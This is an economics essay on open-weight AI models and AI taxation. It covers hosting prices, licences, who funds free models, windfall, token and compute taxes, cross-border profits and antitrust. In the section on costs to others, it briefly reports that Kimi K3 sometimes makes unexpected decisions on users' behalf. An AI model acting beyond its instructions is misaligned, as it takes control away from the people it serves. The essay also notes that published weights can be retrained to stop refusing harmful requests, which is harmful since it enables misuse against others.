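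In August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max but withheld the weights, unlike those of its earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba charged foreign customers $2 per million input tokens for the August model and charges $1.50 for the closed one, so withholding the weights didn't lead to a higher price. Customers could still choose other labs' models. The comparison is rough because companies decide for themselves which models to publish.

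### Why the weights are only part of what users need

Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so a user needs 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. At $2 an hour per chip, including power, running them for a year costs about $245,000. The same money would buy about 16 billion output tokens from Moonshot at its list price of $15 per million. A company that needs fewer than 16 billion output tokens a year is better off paying a host, which can share the chips among many customers.

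Publishing model weights has had its clearest effect on hosting. In 2025 Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies selling access to the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. The most they found for any model was 19. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, and five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

But hosts of the same weights don't all sell the same service. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models and found that prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. On a short set of maths problems, hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got between 40 and 75 percent right. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price was almost useless as a guide to accuracy.

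Licences can also bring back some of the exclusion that publishing a model's weights removes. Li Daili (2026) reports on the Chinese technology site IT168 that hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue must negotiate with Moonshot before selling access to Kimi K3. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, has a similar rule for its M3 model, while DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have a permissive licence without such a threshold. Anyone can download K3, but the companies best able to undercut Moonshot need its permission to sell access to the model.

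### Two cases for treating models as public goods

Tan and colleagues argue that open source AI can't give everyone access unless governments also pay to run, adapt and maintain the models. They compare a model to a lighthouse whose owner charges passing ships. Any number of ships can steer by the light, but whoever collects the fees has power over who benefits. They therefore think public institutions should both fund models and have a say in how they are run.

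They consider the objection that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply, and reply that this arrangement is fragile because a sponsor such as Meta can tighten its licence or stop publishing. Alibaba's decision in November supports their argument about future models. The argument is weaker for existing models, since other hosts can keep running permissively licensed weights after the developer loses interest.

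Their evidence therefore supports funding training more than funding hosting. All the strongest open models they knew of came from well-funded companies. In May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million downloads a month, compared with 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from a non-profit institute. During a chip shortage, some public money for hosting would also go to chip owners as scarcity rent.

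In Zhang and Zhang's theoretical model, a developer restricts access until the extra profit from doing so equals what it loses in users, know-how and reputation. The developer ignores the benefits of openness to everyone else, so it ends up more closed than would be best for society. This argument works if openness does outsiders more good than harm, which may not be true of an AI model that can help plan a cyberattack.

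Zhang and Zhang's index of how public a model is doesn't measure rivalry well. Llama scores 0.77, Qwen 0.63 and Claude 0.54, each an average of scores for non-rivalry, ease of access and effects on outsiders. Qwen gets only 0.30 for non-rivalry, while Claude gets 0.98, because that score depends on the limits and crowding of the developer's own service. But anyone can run Qwen's weights elsewhere, however busy Alibaba's servers are. With full marks for non-rivalry, Qwen would score 0.87 and overtake Llama. Zhang and Zhang suggest tax credits for models above a certain score, and a closed lab could move closer to that score by raising its usage limits.

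### The savings that users left unclaimed

Nagle and Yue tested whether customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, took advantage of free weights. They matched each model's daily use and its hosts' prices from May to September 2025 to its test scores. They looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than some open model, and calculated what would have happened if customers had switched. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, cost $0.18 per million tokens and scored 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 and scored 67 percent, yet customers used it far more.

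Switching from closed to open models would have cut the average price by about 71 percent and raised test scores by 14 percent, saving OpenRouter's customers about $32 million over 14 weeks. Nagle and Yue applied the same savings rate to an estimated $35.1 billion world market and calculated potential savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size and the savings rate give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid for equivalent closed ones, and found that open models had actually saved people only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

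The $24.8 billion estimate is probably too high, even if OpenRouter is typical of the whole market, because it assumes that an open model needs as many tokens as a closed one to do the same work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median. Kimi K3's output price was half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on it cost only 29 percent less.

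Society would not gain the whole amount either. If a closed model costs as much to run as an open one, each dollar a customer saves by switching is a dollar the lab loses. The estimate is therefore a better measure of the labs' margins than of wasted value.

Customers may have good reasons to pay that margin, such as quality that tests don't measure, the cost of switching and a supplier they can hold responsible. Nagle and Yue also attribute some of the spending to misunderstanding. Some managers they spoke to believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign operatives could intercept requests to a Chinese model running on the company's own machines. Better information would help correct these misunderstandings, but the other reasons reflect real differences between the products.

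In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, the main difficulties came after a company had chosen a model. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 51 percent of developers using open models ran them in finished products, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 27 percent named computing and infrastructure costs as a challenge and 24 percent named upkeep, while 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, helped run the survey and campaigns for open source.

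Closed models were much more common in finished products at large companies than at small ones, but open models were not. SlashData concludes that money and expertise aren't the obstacle to using open models, since large companies have more of both. Large companies may also care more about legal guarantees, which would produce the same pattern.

Since then, many developers on OpenRouter have switched. Taboga estimates the following weekly use:

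| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of these four labs' closed models still grew 39-fold over the period. Other developers accounted for most of the new use, though not all of them publish their weights. On a similar service from the software company Vercel, open-weight models handled 56 percent of tokens in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

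These services attract price-conscious programmers, but few of the American businesses that Ramp tracks use open-weight models. In July Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but 4 percent of the revenue.

Even the direction of the whole market is hard to judge from OpenRouter. Lambert (2026) warns in *How big is the open model economy today?* that all measures of open-model use are very imprecise, and reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day for customers who have adapted open models to their own needs. All of OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day in late November, based on the weekly total in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

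### Who pays for a free model

If everyone can use a model without paying, each company has a reason to let another train it. Followers can also build on what others publish. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, projects that the cost of matching an earlier frontier model will fall from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions, partly because each new open model gives the next developer a better starting point.

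Developers can free ride on a model with unpublished weights by training on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. No court has ruled on the accusations, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

Current sales don't seem to explain why companies publish model weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses records from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, to estimate what developers gain from openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the cost at the time. Jamison and Yu conclude that developers expect to be repaid later. They infer those expectations from what companies did, so they may be mistaking a subsidy or an error for foresight.

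Some companies use their open-weight models to help sell another product. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to states, but it also fits chip makers. Nvidia, which publishes its own Nemotron models, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026. If its free models raised sales by 1 percent for one quarter, Nvidia would take in another $820 million, or roughly $500 million after costs at its 2024 operating margin. That would pay for a large training run.

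Alibaba sells cloud computing, so free Qwen models bring customers to its data centres. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Li cites its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company doesn't want to depend on another firm's AI as it has depended on Apple's phones. A free model can also hurt rivals that sell only AI models. DeepSeek gains a reputation among programmers.

The Chinese state supports the industry through investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power. Taboga cautions against assuming that any one model's low price reflects a subsidy, because good engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices.

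All these motives weaken as a company approaches the lead. A leader that publishes its best model gives up the premium it could charge, while a follower gives up little because customers wouldn't have paid much for its model anyway. Leading American labs publish mostly smaller models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, and keep their flagships closed. Alibaba's withdrawal and the stricter licences at Moonshot and MiniMax fit the same pattern. If it holds, the best free models will usually trail the best paid ones, and the supply of free models will depend on some well-funded company always being behind. Companies can also move the other way, and Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

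### How each classification changes the case for release

If a model is a public good, its price should be close to the cost of running it. On OpenRouter in mid-2025, closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents. If a closed model also cost 23 cents to run, and publishing its weights doubled its use, customers would save $1.63 on every million tokens they already bought, at the lab's expense. The extra use would add about 82 cents of net value, assuming demand rises steadily as the price falls. Society would gain the 82 cents, but the lab would lose twice that much, and someone else would have to pay for the next model.

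Publishing a model's weights lowers prices only if hosts can compete. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, similar to what closed labs charged for their better models. K3's licence limits the large hosts that might charge less.

If the lab's income is innovation profit, a law requiring it to publish the model's weights could remove its reason to train the model. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model, then earns $200 million a month above running costs for eight months, until competitors match it, for a total of $1.6 billion. If it had to publish the weights at launch, other companies hosting the model would take most of that income, and the lab would lose money by training it.

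A law requiring publication after eight months would cost the lab much less, but it would also give the public less, because an equally good open model would exist by then. The lab might still object if its weights revealed methods it planned to use again.

Voluntary releases by rivals have not had this effect so far. Days after Moonshot launched K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a leading index. This shows a closed lab can respond to an open competitor, but not that it would keep investing if it had to give away its own newest model.

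If the income is monopoly rent, publishing the weights acts as competition policy by turning one seller into many. This works best against rent that comes from having the only good model, and does little for a company that depends on an assistant holding years of its documents. Taboga adds that publishing weights gives rivals none of the search tools, security guarantees and computers that make up a finished service. Moonshot itself ran short of computers and stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3.

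Taboga concludes that open weights move rents around without eliminating them. In the three days around K3's launch, shares in Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, fell 35 percent and those in MiniMax fell 17 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, lost less than 2 percent. Chip stocks also fell and there was war news on the same days, so it is impossible to say how much of this K3 caused, but one would expect this pattern if a new open model mainly hurts companies that sell similar models.

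Publishing models can increase the scarcity rent on chips by making AI cheaper and so more widely used. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3-fold to 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in the list price of an open model. Mozilla doesn't give a reason, but a likely one is the chip shortage, which can make even a model with free weights expensive to run.

### Costs to other people

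A non-rival model should be available to everyone only if its use doesn't harm others. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, neither the criminal nor the developer bears the full harm. A lab that sells access can watch for such misuse and close the account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without supervision and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

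The developer also can't recall a published model or repair everyone's copies. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot can correct this in its own service, but other copies keep the fault until their users replace them.

This makes it worth waiting for evidence, even when publication looks beneficial on average. Suppose a model would be worth $4 billion a year to the public for two years, with a 5 percent chance that criminals could use it to do $100 billion of damage. Publishing it now has an expected value of $3 billion, or $8 billion of benefits minus $5 billion of expected damage. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the danger is real, waiting and publishing only if the model proves safe is worth $3.8 billion. But if the developer could publish now and withdraw the model after a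 year if it proved dangerous, limiting the damage to $10 billion, publishing immediately would be worth $7.3 billion. In this example, immediate publication is the best choice only if the developer can undo it.

The benefits of releasing open weights are as uncertain as the dangers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a path between open and closed release, notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of open-weight models. It relies on evidence from other kinds of openness, such as an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. Research papers and ordinary software are imperfect comparisons, because few help an unskilled person do something dangerous.

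Releasing another model also adds little misuse if an equally capable one is already free to download. Because open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, withholding the weights of the best closed models gives defenders about half a year to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run something similar without supervision. That time is useful only if defenders can and do use the closed models.

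Not publishing dangerous models is itself a public good. It is hard to provide because everyone benefits if all developers hold back, but a single release is enough to undo the caution of the others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets provide too little AI safety for a similar reason, since a company bears the cost of its precautions while the benefits go to everyone. They add that sharing safety research can spread dangerous capabilities, because the two are sometimes hard to separate. Similarly, published weights let outside researchers study a model's internal workings and find its faults, but people who want to exploit those faults can find them the same way.

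Governments have mostly regulated a different risk, that a foreign company could obtain official data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. These rules don't stop a criminal from downloading the weights, and a trusted host can run the same model without sending any data to China. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Most American AI labs signed an open letter that July warning that broad restrictions would deny companies cheap models and weaken competition.

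Testing before publication would address misuse more directly than a rule about a model's country of origin. Someone other than the developer would need to judge the results, because the developer may have a commercial interest in the verdict. A lab that earns its money by selling access gains from calling its model too dangerous to publish, while a company that sells chips or cloud computing gains from calling the same model safe.

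## How each classification changes the case for taxation

A tax takes only part of the income from a model and leaves the lab in control of the weights, whereas a law that forces the lab to publish them can wipe out that income. A tax may also discourage the lab from building the next model, depending on the kind of income it falls on.

### Taxes on rent and taxes on the normal return

The fund that put $100 million into an AI data centre could have earned 8 percent a year elsewhere. If the government taxes only data centre profits, at 25 percent, a data centre earning 8 percent leaves the fund with 6 percent, and the fund will invest elsewhere next time. If the data centre earns 12 percent because chips are scarce, 4 of those points are rent. A 90 percent tax on only those 4 points would leave the fund with 8.4 percent, so it would still build.

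Economists have applied this reasoning to land since the nineteenth century, because a field doesn't disappear when its owner earns less from it. It also applies to monopoly rent. The seller who charges $10 for something that costs $5, and sells 100 units, makes $500. If the government takes half of that profit, the seller keeps $250 at the old price and less at any other, so the price stays at $10. A 3 percent tax on revenue, by contrast, works like a rise in cost from $5 to about $5.15. If the elasticity of demand stays at 2, the most profitable price becomes $10.31 and customers buy 6 percent less. A profits tax of just under 6 percent would raise the same money without changing the price.

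Classifying frontier AI capability as a public good gives a reason to fund training through taxes. A price that covers training already excludes some people who value the answers at more than the running cost, and a tax on each answer would exclude more. A government that wanted people to pay only the running cost would have to fund the training itself, and taxes on land or chip rents would be the least harmful way to raise the money.

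### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* asks what a government should tax as machines take over more of the work. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is half of output when capital receives a third of income, and less than a tenth when capital receives 90 percent.

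In the first stage, while people still do the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of a person's money whether they spend it now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 of goods, the same as after a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. They estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all American taxes. They would tax the normal return to capital only if the government couldn't raise consumption taxes high enough.

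Their caution about taxing capital does not extend to rents. Their model supports rates close to 100 percent on truly fixed inputs, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites. If a government can't separate these inputs from ordinary capital, it has to tax both at one rate. If it also can't raise consumption taxes any further, their presence justifies a higher rate on both, because the part of the tax that falls on the fixed inputs does no damage.

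In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, so a tax on human consumption misses most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. From $100 trillion of capital, people would receive $4 trillion a year. With fast growth and a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate is about 11 percent.

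*The future of tax policy*, a shorter article by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), compares taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek discloses in it that he holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the analysis. A lab would welcome the advice to leave computing untaxed, but that advice follows from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should not tax the inputs to production. Anthropic would also have less reason to welcome heavy taxes on monopoly rent. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, lists the two economists among advocates of taxes on robots and tokens, though their paper leaves robot taxes mainly to the second stage and, for now, would apply token taxes only to consumers.

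The economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) responded to an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. He thinks a shift to consumption taxes would be less disruptive than they suggest, since most rich countries already have them. Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this in their final version. Weinzierl expects the loss of work to be the harder problem, and he doubts that a universal basic income would solve it. He would rather use the tax system to subsidize many kinds of work, including tasks that are unpaid today.

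Weinzierl's other objections concern capital. He argues that taxes also make the public see an economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit could far outweigh some lost investment. If he is right, the line between rent and normal return matters less, because a government might reasonably tax income that the labs had fully earned. He also wonders why AI systems that control their own resources would "allow" people to tax them. The model's arithmetic also applies to a government or non-profit organisation that runs such systems for human benefit and so has no need to tax them, but this only partly answers his question.

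### The five-lab race with a tax

In the five-lab race, each lab spends $10 billion for a one-in-five chance of $55 billion. Its expected profit is therefore $1 billion, compared with a normal return of $0.8 billion.

Suppose the government taxes profits at 50 percent and gives the losers nothing. The winner pays $22.5 billion of its $45 billion profit. Each lab has a one-in-five chance of owing that tax, which lowers its expected return by $4.5 billion, from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $3.5 billion. Labs would drop out until three were left, each with an expected gain of about $830 million.

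If the government also covers half of each loser's loss, each lab expects $0.5 billion. Whether that is enough depends on when the government pays. If it pays half of the $10 billion as the lab spends it, the lab has only $5 billion of its own money at stake and needs $0.4 billion for a normal return, so all five still enter. If it pays at the end of the year, each lab has tied up the full $10 billion and needs $0.8 billion, so one of the five drops out.

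| Tax | Each of five labs expects ($ billion) | Normal return it needs ($ billion) | Labs that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 50%, nothing for losers | −3.5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 50%, losers repaid at the end | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 50%, half of spending repaid at once | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 |

The tax in the last row is a cash-flow tax. The company deducts all its spending when it is made, pays tax on all its revenue when it arrives, gets no deduction for interest, and receives a payment from the government when the result is negative. The government acts as a silent partner, putting $25 billion into the race and getting back $27.5 billion. Of the $2.5 billion gain, $2 billion is a normal return on the government's own money and $0.5 billion is half of the labs' combined rent, which it collects without having to estimate a normal return.

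Korinek and Lockwood call this equal treatment of gains and losses difficult to implement, and recent losses at AI companies show why. OpenAI and Anthropic together lost about $29 billion on operations in 2025. Under equal treatment, at the American corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government would have owed them about $6 billion. American law instead lets a company subtract past losses from later profits, which helps a lab only if it survives.

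Without refunds, a quasi-rent is easy to mistake for a rent because taxing it can seem harmless. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $13.9 billion more than it cost to serve its customers. A 50 percent tax on that margin would have raised $7 billion, and Anthropic would have kept every model running, because each still earned more than its running cost. But the tax would have increased the company's operating loss from $0.7 billion to more than $7 billion, and few investors would then pay for another model. Promising to collect the tax only once would do little to reassure them, because the government could collect it again.

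Losing two of the five labs isn't necessarily bad, since it saves $20 billion, but one of those two might have built something better than the other three did.

### Windfall taxes and windfall clauses

Lawmakers and economists have proposed many AI taxes, and two surveys of them came out in October 2026: Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report. Ramzanali groups his 34 options by who would pay. Ten fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate, while five are general reforms. Most of them tax what companies buy, sell or own. Only the windfall profits tax is meant to target profit above a normal return.

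| Proposal | What it taxes | If labs earn a rent | If labs earn a normal return or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall profits tax | Profit above a set return | Takes part of the rent, and prices stay the same | Raises nothing |
| Token or revenue tax | Sales | Lowers the lab's profit and raises prices | Customers pay nearly all of it |
| Compute or data-centre tax | Investment | Mostly misses the lab's rent | Slows the building of data centres |
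| Data tax | Use or sale of text and records | Takes some rent if the data is unique | Discourages use of data that anyone could share |

Suppose a windfall tax took half of any profit above a 10 percent return on capital. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its listing, so its threshold would be about $14 billion a year. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $10 billion a year, so it would owe nothing. The same formula would have raised about $30 billion from Nvidia in the year to January 2025, even with five years of research spending counted as capital. Judging by these accounts, a windfall tax on AI would for now fall mostly on chipmakers.

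The threshold is also easy to dispute. If Anthropic earns $25 billion on the same capital, a normal return of 8 percent leaves nearly $14 billion to tax, while a 20 percent return leaves nothing. A company that has promised to spend $900 billion on computing can make a good case for the higher figure. Its profit in a given year also depends on when its accountants record the cost of research computing.

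A windfall clause is a voluntary promise by a company to share exceptional profits with the public. It resembles a tax that gives losing companies no relief, but the profit threshold can be set so high that it hardly affects companies' plans. If all five labs in the race promised a tenth of any profit above $40 billion, the winner would pay $0.5 billion. Each lab's expected gain would fall by $0.1 billion, to $0.9 billion, and all five would still enter. Korinek and Lockwood see such clauses as insurance against a future in which AI companies earn enormous sums. However, a company has the most reason to escape the promise when it becomes valuable.

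### Taxes on tokens and revenue

In 2026 Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5 percent. The money would create jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies for similar purposes (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*).

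Casar argued in The American Prospect that such a tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objects that it is hard to say what one token is. His objection has merit against a fixed charge per token. In September 2026 American businesses paid Anthropic about 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, so a charge of 10 cents per million would be 11 percent of Anthropic's price and 21 percent of OpenAI's. Casar's bill avoids this problem by taxing value, and the revenue option covers subscriptions, where tokens have no individual price.

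A tax on revenue is heavy for a lab that loses money. A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $510 million, nearly as much as its operating loss of $567 million. But Anthropic would probably pass most of the tax on to customers. Rivals would owe the same tax, and if competition already keeps prices close to costs, all of them would have to charge more. Companies that run open-weight models on their own chips buy no tokens and would avoid the tax, so customers would have one more reason to leave the closed labs.

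Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers, as most sales taxes do. Suppose a lab sells $100 of tokens to a company that makes a coding assistant, and the company sells the assistant for $150. If both sales count as AI revenue, a 3 percent tax collects $3 from the lab and $4.50 from the company, for a total of $7.50, or 5 percent of the final price. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, also warn that a token tax on business use would raise the prices of other goods. An exemption would remove much of the revenue, because businesses buy much of what the labs sell.

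Supporters who mainly want to slow the loss of jobs would answer that higher prices are the purpose. Gordon and Patel reply that a tax can't both slow AI and raise money well, because sharply reducing the use of AI leaves little to tax. Casar's starting rates are too low to change many companies' plans, so the bill would at first be a small sales tax.

### Taxes on computing and data centres

The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which argues against such taxes. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, expects a compute tax to slow productivity growth and send investment abroad. The economist Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands.

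These critics treat chips as ordinary capital, which is right over several years but not during a shortage. In the earlier example, a limit of 100 million answers a day keeps the price at three cents, two cents above cost. A tax of one cent an answer wouldn't raise the price, because the data centres would still produce as many answers as they could and customers would pay no more for them. The owners' rent would fall from two cents an answer to one, and the government would collect $1 million a day. Later the tax would lead the owners to build fewer data centres, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. A compute tax would therefore do the least damage if it ended with the shortage and companies expected it to.

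Another weakness of a tax on training runs is that labs keep finding ways to train with less computation. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a tax starting at that threshold would have missed them.

Two senators have proposed other ways to tax data centres. Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from deducting the full cost of AI data-centre equipment in the year they buy it, unless the building meets a high environmental standard. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Tax Foundation) that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Nearly all of that would come early, and the bill would reduce revenue from 2034 because companies would still get their deductions later.

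A cash-flow tax combines the immediate deduction with no deduction for interest, but American law lets companies deduct most of their interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* describes the result as a subsidy for borrowing to build AI data centres. Suppose a profitable company borrows $100 million at 8 percent for a data centre that returns $108 million a year later and is then worthless. The project earns no rent. The company saves $21 million in tax at once and pays $21 million a year later, in effect an interest-free loan from the government, which is a subsidy worth about $1.7 million. Ending the interest deduction would remove the subsidy by raising the later tax payment to $22.7 million. Warner's bill would instead end the immediate deduction, which would penalise companies that build with their own money.

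Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax in the "low single digits" on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4 percent tax would take 40 percent of net income from an operator that keeps 10 cents of each dollar it receives, and 200 percent from one that keeps 2 cents. Amazon's cloud division, which had a 37 percent margin in 2024, would have paid about 11 percent. The tax therefore takes the smallest share of income from the companies most likely to be earning a rent.

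Taxes on data centres' electricity and water use have a separate justification, which holds even if no lab ever earns a rent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how data centres can raise their neighbours' bills. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax equal to the cost a data centre imposes on others gives its owner a reason to use less. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Data centres also pay ordinary property taxes. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of its data centres, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

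### Taxes on data

Ramzanali lists a general data tax, a tax on surveillance data and a tax on data brokers. Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could count human-produced training samples and give credits to developers that pay creators. They point out that a credit for the total amount paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while a credit for the number of people paid would encourage many small payments.

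The case for such a tax depends on which claim about training data it is meant to serve. A tax on the volume of public text would fall hardest on small developers, for whom data is a large expense, and would discourage a use that takes nothing away from other readers. A tax meant to keep open sites running has to send them the revenue, and Faivre and Cen warn that governments can spend it elsewhere unless the law prevents it. The best target is the income of platforms that sell access to what volunteers wrote. Reddit would have run its site without the licence fees, so taxing them would not make it close, though a very high rate might make it stop selling access.

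### Profits that cross borders

Suppose a lab makes a $1 billion profit in the United States, where the tax rate is 21 percent. It moves the rights to its model's weights to a subsidiary in a country that charges 5 percent, and pays that subsidiary $900 million a year to use them. Its total tax falls from $210 million to $66 million. Tax authorities expect such payments to match what unrelated companies would charge each other, but no unrelated company sells the rights to a comparable model. Weights are also easier to move than land or a finished data centre because they are a file. This makes the rent on them the hardest to tax, although in theory a tax on it would do no harm.

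Taxing AI profits is harder for countries that import AI. In Wossnig's simulation, the United Kingdom sends about an eighth of its output abroad as licence fees, and its profits tax can't reach a company that books the profit elsewhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour token taxes for this reason, since a surcharge at the point of sale raises money where people use AI, not where companies host the models. But customers in the importing country may end up paying most of the surcharge. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, object that the burden of AI taxes in general ultimately falls on people. They would rather tax rents across the whole digital economy and fix the rules on cross-border profits. Korinek and Lockwood add that the leading AI countries could initiate an agreement on common rules, but those countries also have the most to gain from keeping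 the profits at home.

### How much revenue to expect

Profits taxes on the labs would raise almost nothing today. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Their suppliers and rivals Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and Amazon paid an effective rate of 1.4 percent. Some of these breaks only delay tax, because a company that deducts the full cost of a data centre at once has less to deduct later. Lautz and colleagues think existing taxes will eventually capture any above-normal returns.

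If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is right, its profits could reach $75 billion to $150 billion a year, and a 21 percent tax on them would raise $16 billion to $32 billion. But a special tax on those profits would fall on recent buyers, who paid for them in advance, and not on anyone who has already sold. A tax on the gain of the founders, staff and early investors would reach the sellers too. That gain is about $1.36 trillion, the company's value minus the $141 billion it raised, and a 20 percent tax on all of it would raise $272 billion. The real figure would be much smaller, since charities, pension funds and many foreign holders owe no such tax, others may not sell for decades, and American law cancels the tax on a gain when the owner dies. The proposed one-time levy that labs would pay in their own shares would not depend on a sale, and it would lead to public ownership.

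Gordon and Patel would focus less on taxing AI and more on taxing income from capital, wherever it arises. That approach doesn't require knowing whether labs, chip makers or the firms that use the models end up with the surplus from AI. They cite projections by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers the federal debt expected in 2056 from 175 percent of national output to between 126 and 136 percent. The largest reduction comes when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the owners of capital, even though the government taxes those gains lightly. If it taxed them at ordinary rates, the debt would fall below its present level of 101 percent.

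## How each classification changes the case for antitrust and regulation

Unlike a tax on income from capital, an antitrust case depends on whether a lab earned its income or extracted it, because competition law generally punishes firms for how they gain or keep market power, not for high returns. American courts allow a company to charge monopoly prices if it won its position with a better product or by luck, but the company breaks the law if it won or kept that position by shutting rivals out. European law also bans unfairly high prices by dominant firms, but authorities seldom bring such cases.

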